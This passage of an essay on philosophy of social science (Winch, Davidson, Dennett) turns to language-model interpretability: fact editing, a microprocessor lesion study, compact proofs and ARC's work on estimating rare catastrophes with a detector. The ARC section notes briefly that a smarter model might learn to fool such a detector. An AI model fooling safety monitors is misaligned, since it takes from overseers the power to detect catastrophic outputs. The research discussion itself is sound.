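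Alasdair MacIntyre replied to Winch in a 1967 paper, also called "The Idea of a Social Science", and doubted that every action is governed by rules. A chess player can make an illegal move, but it's hard to say what the wrong way of going for a walk would be. Winch partly conceded the point in the preface to his 1990 edition, where he wrote of behaviour that follows rules or is relevantly analogous to behaviour that does. Pettit thinks Winch didn't need to concede it, because people can follow many rules in practice without having a formula for them.

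Winch's argument requires only rules for applying concepts, which are easier to find than rules for walking. Taking a walk is different from pacing out a boundary or following a suspect. If someone joins a detective who is following a suspect and thinks they are taking a walk, she has misapplied the concept, even though neither of them has walked incorrectly.

### Whose rule is it?

In his strongest argument for the second step, Winch compares commands with thunder. Thunderstorms occurred long before anyone had a concept of them, but Winch thinks it makes no sense to suppose that people gave and obeyed commands before they had any idea of command and obedience. Two events can count as an order and obedience to it only if the people involved understand them in some such way.

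Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, apply this to families. Two people can be brother and sister without knowing it, but to live as a family they have to recognise each other as parents, children or siblings. Families also live differently where people have different ideas about what a family is. In the Trobriand Islands, the male head of the household was the mother's brother. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski argued that Freud's theory of the Oedipus complex, which reflects European family values, could not simply be applied there.

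These examples don't show that every social action depends so closely on the agent's concepts. Signing a contract requires some idea of an agreement, but an employer can exploit a worker without having the concept of exploitation. An observer can then supply the concept that the participants lack, but applies it to things they do understand themselves to be doing, such as hiring, working and paying.

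The second step also assumes that rules belong to groups. Winch argued that nobody could set up a standard in complete isolation, because only other people can provide an outside check on what one does. Pettit thinks Winch drew this conclusion too quickly. A solitary person might notice that she judges badly in poor light or when she is tired, and come to treat only her judgements in good conditions as correct. Pettit accepts that human beings get this check from one another, but regards that as a deep fact about our species, not a logical necessity. If he is right, Winch's second step holds for people but doesn't rule out a lone rule-follower of some other kind.

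### Liquidity preference and baptism

The third step is compatible with using technical terms, which Winch explicitly allows. His example is "liquidity preference", John Maynard Keynes's term for the wish to hold wealth as money rather than in assets that are harder to sell. Business people don't generally use this term when they run their firms, but an economist can apply it only to people who deal in money, profit, cost and risk, and has to understand those concepts to do so. Winch says this connection makes the economist's account an account of economic activity rather than theology.

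Winch says much the same about psychoanalysis. An analyst may explain a patient's neurosis in terms the patient wouldn't understand. If the explanation refers to something that happened between the patient and his father, the analyst still needs the concepts people use in family life.

Winch objected to the way the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto grouped Christian baptism with pagan purification rites that used water or blood. Pareto thought that people gave different reasons for these rites but that the same tendency lay behind them all. Winch argued that a Christian would strenuously deny that they were the same kind of thing. In his view, Pareto claimed to explain the rites after removing the ideas that made them what they were.

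Pareto could reasonably answer that people who reject a comparison may be wrong about what moves them, and that a common cause behind baptism and sacrifice would be a real discovery. Winch's third step doesn't exclude this, because it only requires the investigator to presuppose the participants' concepts. Pareto must know what baptism is to say that the tendency he proposes explains it, but he doesn't need Christians to approve of the explanation. If Winch thought they must approve, he needed a further argument.

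### Word frequencies in Chinese

Weber asked for both an intelligible meaning and evidence of regularity. Winch objects that this makes understanding seem incomplete without statistics. He imagines an observer who mistakes a tribe's magical rites for a crude form of science. Figures on how often people perform the rites won't correct this mistake. The observer needs a better account of what the rites are.

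Winch compares this with learning Chinese. Someone could know the probability of every Chinese word without realising that the words belonged to a language. A person who understands Chinese can grasp the point of what people say in it.

Winch also criticized a passage in which Weber leaves out the participants' concepts. Weber describes workers who receive pieces of metal and hand them to other people in return for objects. In his description, men in helmets come and give the metal back if someone takes it. Winch complained that Weber had lost sight of the wages, purchases and property he wanted to discuss. The description is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a wage from a gift of metal.

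Regularities can still be evidence against an interpretation, and Wittgenstein used one this way. James Frazer's *The Golden Bough* describes African communities that ask a Rain King for rain. Wittgenstein noticed that they ask when the rainy season arrives, and he concluded that they can't believe the king makes it rain, or they would ask him in the dry months. The timing gave him a reason to reject one interpretation, though he still had to find another. Winch accepted that statistics may suggest an interpretation is wrong, and denied only that they are the final court of appeal.

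His criticism of Weber is therefore right about identifying an action, but less convincing about motives. Suppose an observer understands what wages and firewood are, and wants to know whether the woodcutter is working for money or to work off his anger. Both explanations make sense, so a better grasp of woodcutting won't help the observer choose between them. Knowing whether the woodcutter stops when he is no longer paid would be more useful.

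Winch's comparison with Chinese concerns only the frequencies of words. It doesn't settle whether a system that can carry on a whole conversation in Chinese by prediction must also lack understanding, a question Winch had no occasion to consider.

### Davidson's "because"

Davidson agreed with Winch about more than one might expect. In the 1963 paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he defines a primary reason for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action, under a particular description, is of that kind. The favourable attitude may be, for example, a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim.

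Davidson gives the example of a man who comes home and flips a switch. The man turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. The explanation therefore depends on how the agent saw the action. Davidson also accepts that when we learn someone's reason, we redescribe what they did and place it among rules, conventions and expectations.

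Davidson denies that redescribing an action is enough to explain it. He takes an example from A. I. Melden, who thought causes were irrelevant to understanding action. A driver raises his arm before a turn, and we explain this by saying that he was signalling. But he could know that the turn is coming, that he ought to signal and how to do it, and still have raised his arm only to wave to a friend. He had a reason to signal, but we haven't yet said that he raised his arm because of it. Davidson argues that causation is the only account anyone has given of this "because".

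This argument relies on the lack of a good alternative, so it would fail if someone found one. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's view became so dominant that philosophers now often regard it as obviously true. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* raises a doubt about it. To explain why an agent acted on one reason and not another, someone who thinks reasons are causes must say that the first reason was motivationally stronger, but someone who denies that reasons are causes can say so too. The person who denies it then has to explain what motivational strength is. It can't be how good the reason seems to the agent, because people sometimes act against their own better judgement. If it means that the agent would have acted differently without that reason, it looks much like causation.

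### Are reasons too close to actions to cause them?

Davidson attributes to Winch and several other philosophers a further argument against treating reasons as causes. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as a stone's impact is from the breaking of a window. But a desire to turn on the light seems logically connected to turning on the light, since we can't say which desire it is without mentioning the action. On this view, the desire can't cause the action.

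Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B", and the sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone. But A still caused B, even when we describe it this way.

A description of a cause can be logically close to the effect and still be informative. If someone says that a tablet dissolved because it was soluble, we learn at least that the water didn't contain a special solvent that would have dissolved anything. Davidson adds that a desire explains more than solubility does, because solubility is just the tendency to dissolve, while a desire also shows itself in feelings and in other actions.

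He also answers the *Blue Book* argument that causes require regularities and reasons don't. We can see that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson thinks a causal claim implies that some law covers the two events, but the law may describe them in quite different terms. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. We wouldn't look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. Similarly, the laws that cover an action and its reason may be neurological or physical, and may not use the concept of a reason. This allows for a complete account of the mechanism, but no one could work out the agent's reason from that account alone.

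Reasons may still be causes even though people usually know their own reasons without evidence. Davidson imagines someone who gives Charles poison, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. This person may be wrong about which motive led to the act. If stating a reason were never a hypothesis, it would be hard to say what the mistake was.

Causation by the right attitudes still isn't sufficient. In "Freedom to Act", a later essay in the same book, Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have given him a reason for it, but he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how attitudes must cause an action for the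 agent to have acted on them. So an investigator who has traced a movement to a belief and a desire may not have found a reason for which the agent acted.

### Testing a stated reason

MacIntyre showed how someone might test whether a stated reason had any effect. A hypnotist tells a man to leave the room after waking. The man gets up, and when someone asks why, he sincerely says that he needs fresh air or has a train to catch. Both are good reasons for leaving a room, but MacIntyre says that we would accept the man's explanation only if he would have stayed without some such reason.

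These are two ways of putting the same causal question. Experimenters could try to answer it by opening a window and cancelling the train, then seeing whether he still leaves. But a hypnotised person may think of another reason, so he would always have a reason when he left, even though none of his reasons was making him leave. The experimenters would do better to compare him with people who have the same reasons but haven't received the suggestion.

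Winch can accept the experiment, because anyone who runs it has to know what catching a train is and recognise the man's remark as an excuse for leaving rather than a comment on the timetable. But Winch can't also hold that an agent's sincere explanation settles why the agent acted.

Charles Taylor drew the line between these two roles in "Understanding and Ethnocentricity" (1985). He rejects what he calls the incorrigibility thesis, the view that investigators must accept people's accounts of themselves. Investigators have to master those accounts to identify what they are explaining, but they can explain it in another language, and Taylor thinks they usually need to. For example, a father may say that he is strict with his son to build character. An observer has to know what building character means to say what the father is trying to do, but may still conclude that he is strict because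 he is jealous.

On Taylor's view, that observer must also make sense of the father's belief that he is building character. This requirement gives a useful test for choosing between explanations. In MacIntyre's case, the hypnotist's instruction explains both why the man left and why he then looked for a reason. The need for fresh air could explain only why he left, but in this case it doesn't.

People's descriptions of themselves also differ from ordinary evidence because correcting them can change the behaviour they describe. A father who comes to see his strictness as jealousy may stop being strict. If he does, the observer's explanation was still right about his past behaviour, but it will no longer predict what he does next.

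### From persons to societies

Pettit divides Winch's book into claims about understanding individuals, which he thinks are sound and important, and claims about understanding societies, most of which he finds badly argued. Winch held that people can follow rules only because of their relations with others, and went on to reject Karl Popper's view that sociologists should explain social facts through individuals and their attitudes, expectations and relations. Pettit replies that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if people need one another in order to think, prices may still rise only because individuals charge more for what they sell.

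Pettit is hardest on Winch's treatment of social laws. The German sociologist Georg Simmel proposed that hatred between religious or political groups is often worst when they share much of their background, because each has to insist on its differences to avoid being confused with the other. Winch thought that such a law spells out something already implicit in our understanding of sects and parties, much as a logician spells out rules that people already use in reasoning. Pettit points out that, on this account, philosophers could confirm by reflection that higher unemployment leads to more crime. But knowing what "unemployed" means to people doesn't tell anyone how unemployment affects the crime rate, and Pettit takes the result as a sign of an earlier mistake.

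Winch later withdrew some of this. In his 1990 preface, he admits to serious distortions in the last chapter and says he drew too cosy a picture when he compared social relations to a conversation. Force also governs many relations between people. A famine or a financial crash may be something that nobody intended and that nobody's concepts covered beforehand.

*Vinten's Sociological Wittgenstein* (Little 2023), a review of a recent book that follows Winch on several points, gives a fuller account of how causes fit in. Human beings do act on meanings, but Little thinks it doesn't follow that causes are irrelevant to social life. Sociologists can explain a crash or an outbreak of civil strife by mechanisms that consist of people acting within particular institutions. In a bank run, for example, depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will do so first, and the bank fails.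 Describing this mechanism requires the concepts of a deposit and a debt, but the mechanism is still causal, and a government guarantee might stop it.

### What his defenders think he meant

Winch's defenders say that many of these criticisms attack a method he never proposed. Hertzberg quotes Winch's reply to an early critic, in which he denies recommending any particular procedure, such as learning the concepts first and applying them to actions afterwards. Winch was asking what makes an inquiry an inquiry into social life. On this reading, he also wasn't telling anthropologists to treat the people they study as authorities on themselves. Hertzberg thinks the question of deferring to people arises only after we have understood what they say, because we can't accept or reject it before then.

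Hertzberg illustrates this with a survey that tries to measure racism by asking people whether they are racist. Many people with white supremacist views would say no, since they believe their views are simply rational. Someone who is appalled by racial inequality might say yes, because she worries that she might have racist reactions herself. A sociologist who took these answers at face value would count the first group as not racist and the second as racist. So self-reports can mislead even when everyone is sincere, and the sociologist has to understand what the respondents meant to see this.

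Lagerspetz and Ahlskog don't think that Winch opposed quantitative research, but they say that researchers can't measure anything until they understand what their measurements are about. A historian who counts deaths in wars must be able to tell a war from a riot, and therefore needs concepts such as "enemy" and "chain of command".

The defenders also reject the charge that Winch was a relativist who thought people with different languages live in different worlds. In a reply that Hertzberg quotes, Winch considers the claim that everyone who uses the word "pain" shares a belief that pain exists. If that is a belief, it must be possible to deny it. But anyone who denies it must mean the same by "pain" as those who affirm it, and so, by that claim, would also share the belief. Winch concludes that a language is not a theory about reality. Two communities can therefore have different concepts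 without contradicting each other, and speakers of one language can disagree about the facts.

*Winch's Idea at sixty-five* (2023) goes further and treats the book as indispensable for the future of sociology. It describes sociology as a second-order study of practices, one that depends on getting the concepts of those practices right. It denies that sociologists have a special method or capacity for critical thinking, and says that their belief that they do has made it hard for them to convince the public. The practices already provide criteria for describing, explaining and criticising what people do.

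This reading makes Winch easier to accept, but it also leaves him claiming less. If he prescribes no method, his argument allows people to look for the causes of an action or test a stated reason by experiment, as long as the result is about the action in question. Davidson, MacIntyre and Taylor could all agree to that.

An outsider also needs a way to check whether she has the concepts right. Hertzberg suggests watching how people disagree and how they correct themselves and one another, which often reveals more than their agreement does. In Schutz's pageant example, an observer who thinks she is watching barter could wait for a visitor to leave with goods and give nothing back. She is probably right if the hosts treat him as a thief, but if they look pleased and give him more, the event may have been a reception.

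## Explanations that leave the system's concepts out

Winch's argument is about explaining actions, so someone who only wants to explain a machine's output could accept it and still leave out the participants' concepts, as Schutz's imagined science of behaviour would. Nobody has such a science of people, but a language model's weights and software contain everything that determines its output.

### A complete causal account

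Let θ be a model's weights and x the text so far. The software computes

P(next token | x) = softmax(F(θ, x))

where F gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole reply. The formula has no term for danger or for a request, and adding one wouldn't improve its predictions. (It doesn't explain why training produced these weights, which is a separate causal question.)

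Researchers can also work out the effect of any intervention on the activations, so they can in principle answer every causal question about the inside of the network.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim based a well-known argument about minds on this sort of completeness. If the physical causes of an event are enough to produce it, a mental cause contributes nothing unless it is identical to some of them. In the case of the bleach advertisement, the argument implies that the danger of the mixture either corresponds to some pattern of activations or plays no part in the refusal. A common reply is that this proves too much, because the voltages in the chip are also enough to produce the output, and by the same reasoning the activations would contribute nothing.

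Stephen Yablo gave a more precise reply in "Mental Causation" (1992). A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour is enough to make it peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so the better explanation is that the triangle was red. Yablo thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what made the difference and leaving out the rest. The full list of activations for one prompt is too specific in the same way as scarlet. If the user adds a comma, many of the activations change slightly, but the model will probably still refuse.

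Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, accept that one could write a whole language model as one giant mathematical function, but they think this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating phrases such as "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" as settling which mechanisms a model contains.

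Causal completeness therefore does not settle which description explains best, and the best one might still not use any ordinary psychological concept. For example, the proportional cause of a refusal could be a distinction that nobody has a word for. Some philosophers go further and argue that concepts such as belief may not correspond to anything inside a system that learns the way neural networks do.

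### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs don't exist. Eliminativism about something is the view that it doesn't exist, which is what most people now think about witches.

Ramsey and colleagues begin with ordinary psychology's assumptions about beliefs. A belief has a content, people can gain or lose it separately from most others, and it can help to cause one act while playing no part in another. For example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at the office. When she goes there, we assume there is a fact about which desire caused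 her to go. Davidson made the same assumption, so Ramsey and colleagues didn't invent it to suit their argument.

They then trained a network, Network A, on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Each proposition had a code of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. In a standard network of this type, each hidden unit computes

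hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to hidden unit j, bⱼ is a constant called the bias, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Training adjusted these numbers until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

Network A has 73 adjustable numbers, counting weights and biases. Each answer depends on many of them at once, and each number also affects the answers to other propositions, so the network has no separate entry for "Dogs have fur" that one could delete, as one could in a database. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a given answer. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales",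 neither of which was in its training set, so it wasn't just looking up answers in a list.

They trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no separate part corresponded to the added proposition. They could have trained any number of further networks that classed "Dogs have fur" as true, each with different weights. Described in terms of units and weights, these networks share nothing that would support a scientific generalisation. Ordinary psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in some real respect, but to the network builder, the networks that might model those people would be a "chaotically disjunctive set".

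The list of codes contains an exception that Ramsey and colleagues don't discuss. The ninth and tenth inputs are off for all sixteen original propositions and on for "Fish have eggs", so only that proposition uses the eight weights leading from these inputs to the hidden units. Someone could change those weights so that the hidden units take the values they have for "Fish have legs". Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs", and its other sixteen answers would stay the same. This is an accident of the coding and doesn't help with the original propositions. It also doesn't show that the eight weights stored the fact, since the rest of the network also contributed to the answer.

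Even if the argument about storage is right, it doesn't by itself show that beliefs don't exist. A theory can be badly wrong about something real, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. But chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule distinguishes these cases, and that we have to judge how much the entities in the old theory differ from those in the new one. Their claim also applies only to networks that spread information widely, have no individually meaningful hidden units, and serve as models of thinking itself, not of the hardware it runs on.

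Historians would still need the concept of belief if eliminativism were true. Schutz's example of Salem applies here too. Courts ask what a defendant believed, and people apologise for having believed a rumour. Nobody could describe these practices without the concept of belief, whatever neuroscientists find in the brain.

### Beliefs at a higher level of description

Several critics replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. This activation pattern defines a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, and the critics suggested that this point might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has an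 activation pattern only while it is processing the relevant input.

A critic can say instead that the belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such tendencies last but deny that they are separate enough to count as beliefs. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying, and ordinarily we think he used one, the other or both. In Network A, all the tendencies depend on the same set of weights, so there is no obvious way to say that one played a role and another did not.

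Other defenders of higher-level explanation, among them the philosopher Andy Clark, have pointed to NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. Researchers grouped its hidden activations by similarity and found that vowels separated from consonants. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with much the same groups. This answers the charge that such networks form a chaotic set, because it shows they can have something in common that a list of their weights doesn't show. But the groups are categories, so finding them doesn't show that the networks share beliefs, which can be true or false.

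Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden system of separate encodings might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Later work on language models has come closer to finding one than they expected. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the vectors for a subject's name until GPT-2 XL no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name accounted for much of the recovery. The researchers then altered the weights of a single layer to change one fact, for instance so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other wordings of the question and left most facts about similar subjects unchanged.

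That looks a lot like what happened to Henry. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that knowing the layer where this tracing method locates a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. An edit can succeed in a layer where the tracing finds little. So, as with the eight weights in Network B, being able to overwrite a fact by changing certain weights isn't evidence that the fact was stored in them.

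In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), Cohen and colleagues found a different problem: edited models often failed to make the further changes a new fact implies. For example, a model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also stop placing it in France. This failure makes the edit look more like a changed answer than a changed belief, though perhaps not decisively, since people also fail to use what they know. Ramsey and colleagues themselves point out that someone can know the keys are in the refrigerator and keep searching the bedroom.

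Facts in language models are thus easier to change one at a time than the 1990 argument implies. This weakens the argument, but it still has some force because nobody has shown that each fact has its own part of the network.

### Patterns that a low-level description misses

Daniel Dennett's account of belief makes the search for separate parts unnecessary. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Dennett thinks the Martians would miss something real if they didn't see this.

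Zenon Pylyshyn makes a similar point in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 911. Once he has dialled 9 and 1, anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A physiologist could perhaps predict it from his nerves and muscles, but that prediction would cover only these movements, not cases in which he uses his other hand or hears about the crash from someone else. In all these cases, he learns of an emergency and knows how to call for help.

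In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says what makes such a pattern more than a convenient fiction. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, even if the description has to include some exceptions. Suppose a researcher records whether a model refused each of a million requests. The raw list takes a million bits. A rule such as "it refuses dangerous requests" is much shorter, but the researcher also has to list the requests it gets wrong, and identifying one request among a million takes about 20 bits. The rule therefore saves space as long as it has fewer than roughly 50,000 exceptions, which means that it is right about 95 per cent of the time. (A cleverer way of coding the exceptions would allow more of them.)

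Dennett accepts that two people might choose different rules with different exceptions, and that there may be nothing further to settle which is correct. The example also shows that the length of a rule depends on who uses it. Someone who knows what is dangerous can use the short rule "It refuses dangerous requests." Someone without that concept would need instructions for sorting the requests, which might be longer than the original list. So Dennett's argument gives a reason to use the participants' concepts to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model has them.

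This kind of description is useful for predicting behavior with little effort, but it can't guarantee that a prediction is right, because the next request may be an exception. It also doesn't easily handle Alice's case. If the assistant had been away, she might have gone to the office anyway to send her e-mail, so observing what she does when the assistant is away won't show which desire she acted on this time. Ramsey and colleagues would say that only something inside her could settle this. Dennett can reply that sometimes there may be no fact about which desire it was, though this gives up part of what Davidson wanted to explain.

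### Three games on a microprocessor

If a complete record of a mechanism were enough to understand it, such a record should be enough for a simple computer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It reads a program's instructions from memory one at a time, and a decoder translates each into signals that control registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

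Jonas and Kording had the chip's full wiring diagram and could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for proper play, so it ran only the first ten seconds. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these recovered what the engineers knew.

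The lesion experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay on and tested whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the 186 matter to only one game because the start of that game happens to need an operation that the others don't. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", but no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong.

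The remaining methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of the five examples in the paper was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method infers that one region influences another if its past activity helps to predict the other's. It found some real connections, but missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers in Pitfall and linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but the researchers could recognise the match only because they already knew what those signals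 were.

None of this recovered the hierarchy of decoder, registers, adders and gates. The data were complete and the lesions were real interventions, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of causal information. Jonas and Kording say the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them.

The missing concepts came from engineering, and the players' concepts were part of the problem. Players naturally sort the chip's behaviour by game, but those categories do not match the operations the chip performs. A researcher who begins with "refusal" or "deception" could make the same mistake with a language model. The study therefore suggests that a full record of a system is not enough to explain it, and that the concepts people use for a system's behaviour may not fit its parts.

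It is less certain how far the lesson of Jonas and Kording's chip study applies to neural networks. They tested their methods in a fairly naive way, and they accept that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can vary their prompts much more freely. But a trained network has no equivalent of the chip designers' diagrams, which show which descriptions of the chip are right.

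### Proofs of what a network will do

For some purposes understanding may not matter. An engineer might only want a guarantee that a network answers correctly at least a certain share of the time. In symbols, if f scores an answer as 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the engineer wants a proven number b such that

average of f over all inputs ≥ b

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such guarantees for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

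The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no insight into how the network works. It took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and four numbers was the longest sequence for which the researchers could feasibly run it. Each additional number would make the proof take at least 64 times as long.

Shorter proofs relied on details of how the networks worked. Each network has one attention head, which controls how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, almost regardless of their positions. It then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, it would put roughly 77 per cent of its attention on 50 and most of the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

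Because the networks work like this, nobody has to check every sequence. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the mixed sequences made from them. Checking only the simpler sequences took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

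To shorten the proofs further, the researchers grouped together all numbers well below the maximum and replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations. They had to assume that anything they couldn't explain worked against the right answer as much as possible. These proofs took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70 per cent accuracy. Some variants guaranteed almost nothing, even though the networks were as accurate as before.

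The results support a connection between short proofs and knowledge of the mechanism. When a network matched the researchers' simplified picture more closely, a proof of the same length usually gave a better guarantee. The guarantee is therefore a partial test of an explanation's faithfulness, since misdescribing the network will weaken it. However, Gross and colleagues say the proofs didn't produce any qualitatively new insight. They also found that small unexplained errors in several parts can combine, in the worst case, into an error much larger than the real one. They suspect there may often be no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel out in practice, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

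Later work has used proofs to judge between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had examined networks trained on this task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) and turned their own, more complete explanation into a proof. The proof ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on one version of the task. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they favour explanations that combine several good qualities, including accuracy and simplicity.

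### Explanations that nobody needs to follow

People wrote the arguments behind these proofs, and other people can read them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on small transformers, wants to remove the need for such arguments. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying a network's behaviour with a mathematical explanation instead of one in natural language.

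ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which covers its work in 2025, explains why this might be useful. Suppose C is a detector that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers want to know how often the detector would fire. They could run the model on random inputs and count, but if catastrophes are very rare they might never see one. Now suppose someone discovers that C fires only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

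10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Counting catastrophes directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

A person can follow this example, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read it and calculate the estimate.

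ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says roughly how good the estimate should be. Averaging N random samples gives an expected squared error of

Var / N

where Var is the variance of the quantity being estimated. The conjecture is that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. If it checks a hundred inputs and the output is 1 each time, it may not conclude that the output is usually 1 unless the explanation gives it grounds to. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't fully precise.

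An explanation could satisfy a crude version of the principle by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to work for many questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. It also proposes a stronger version in which finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor. So far ARC reports algorithms that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems with random structure, which are still far from language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

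ARC says that a mechanistic estimate finds the reason the average is what it is, whereas sampling only shows that there must be one. "Reason" here is close to what Hempel wanted from an explanation, a derivation of the outcome from conditions and laws, and is unrelated to a reason for acting. If the programme succeeds, it will produce explanations in this sense that help nobody to understand anything. Developers could still use it to estimate how likely a disaster is, and when deciding whether to release a model they might reasonably care more about that than about understanding.

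Whether such an explanation leaves out the participants' concepts depends on what it explains. The proofs about small transformers need a function f that marks each answer right or wrong. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, f takes one line of code. A proof that a model refuses dangerous requests would need an f that recognises danger and refusal, and nobody knows how to write one. ARC suggests that developers could build the catastrophe detector from many copies of a language model, which would carefully investigate whether an output is suspicious. It admits that such a detector would be imperfect and that a smarter model might learn to fool it. The explanation could then be entirely mathematical, but what it guaranteed would depend on whether the detector's classifications matched people's concept of a catastrophe.

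## How researchers assign meaning to a network's internal states

Most interpretability researchers want explanations they can read, although ARC is working towards ones that nobody has to read. Readable explanations need words for what happens inside a network. Some researchers choose a concept in advance and train a probe to detect it. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, and name the features afterwards.

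### Where the words come in

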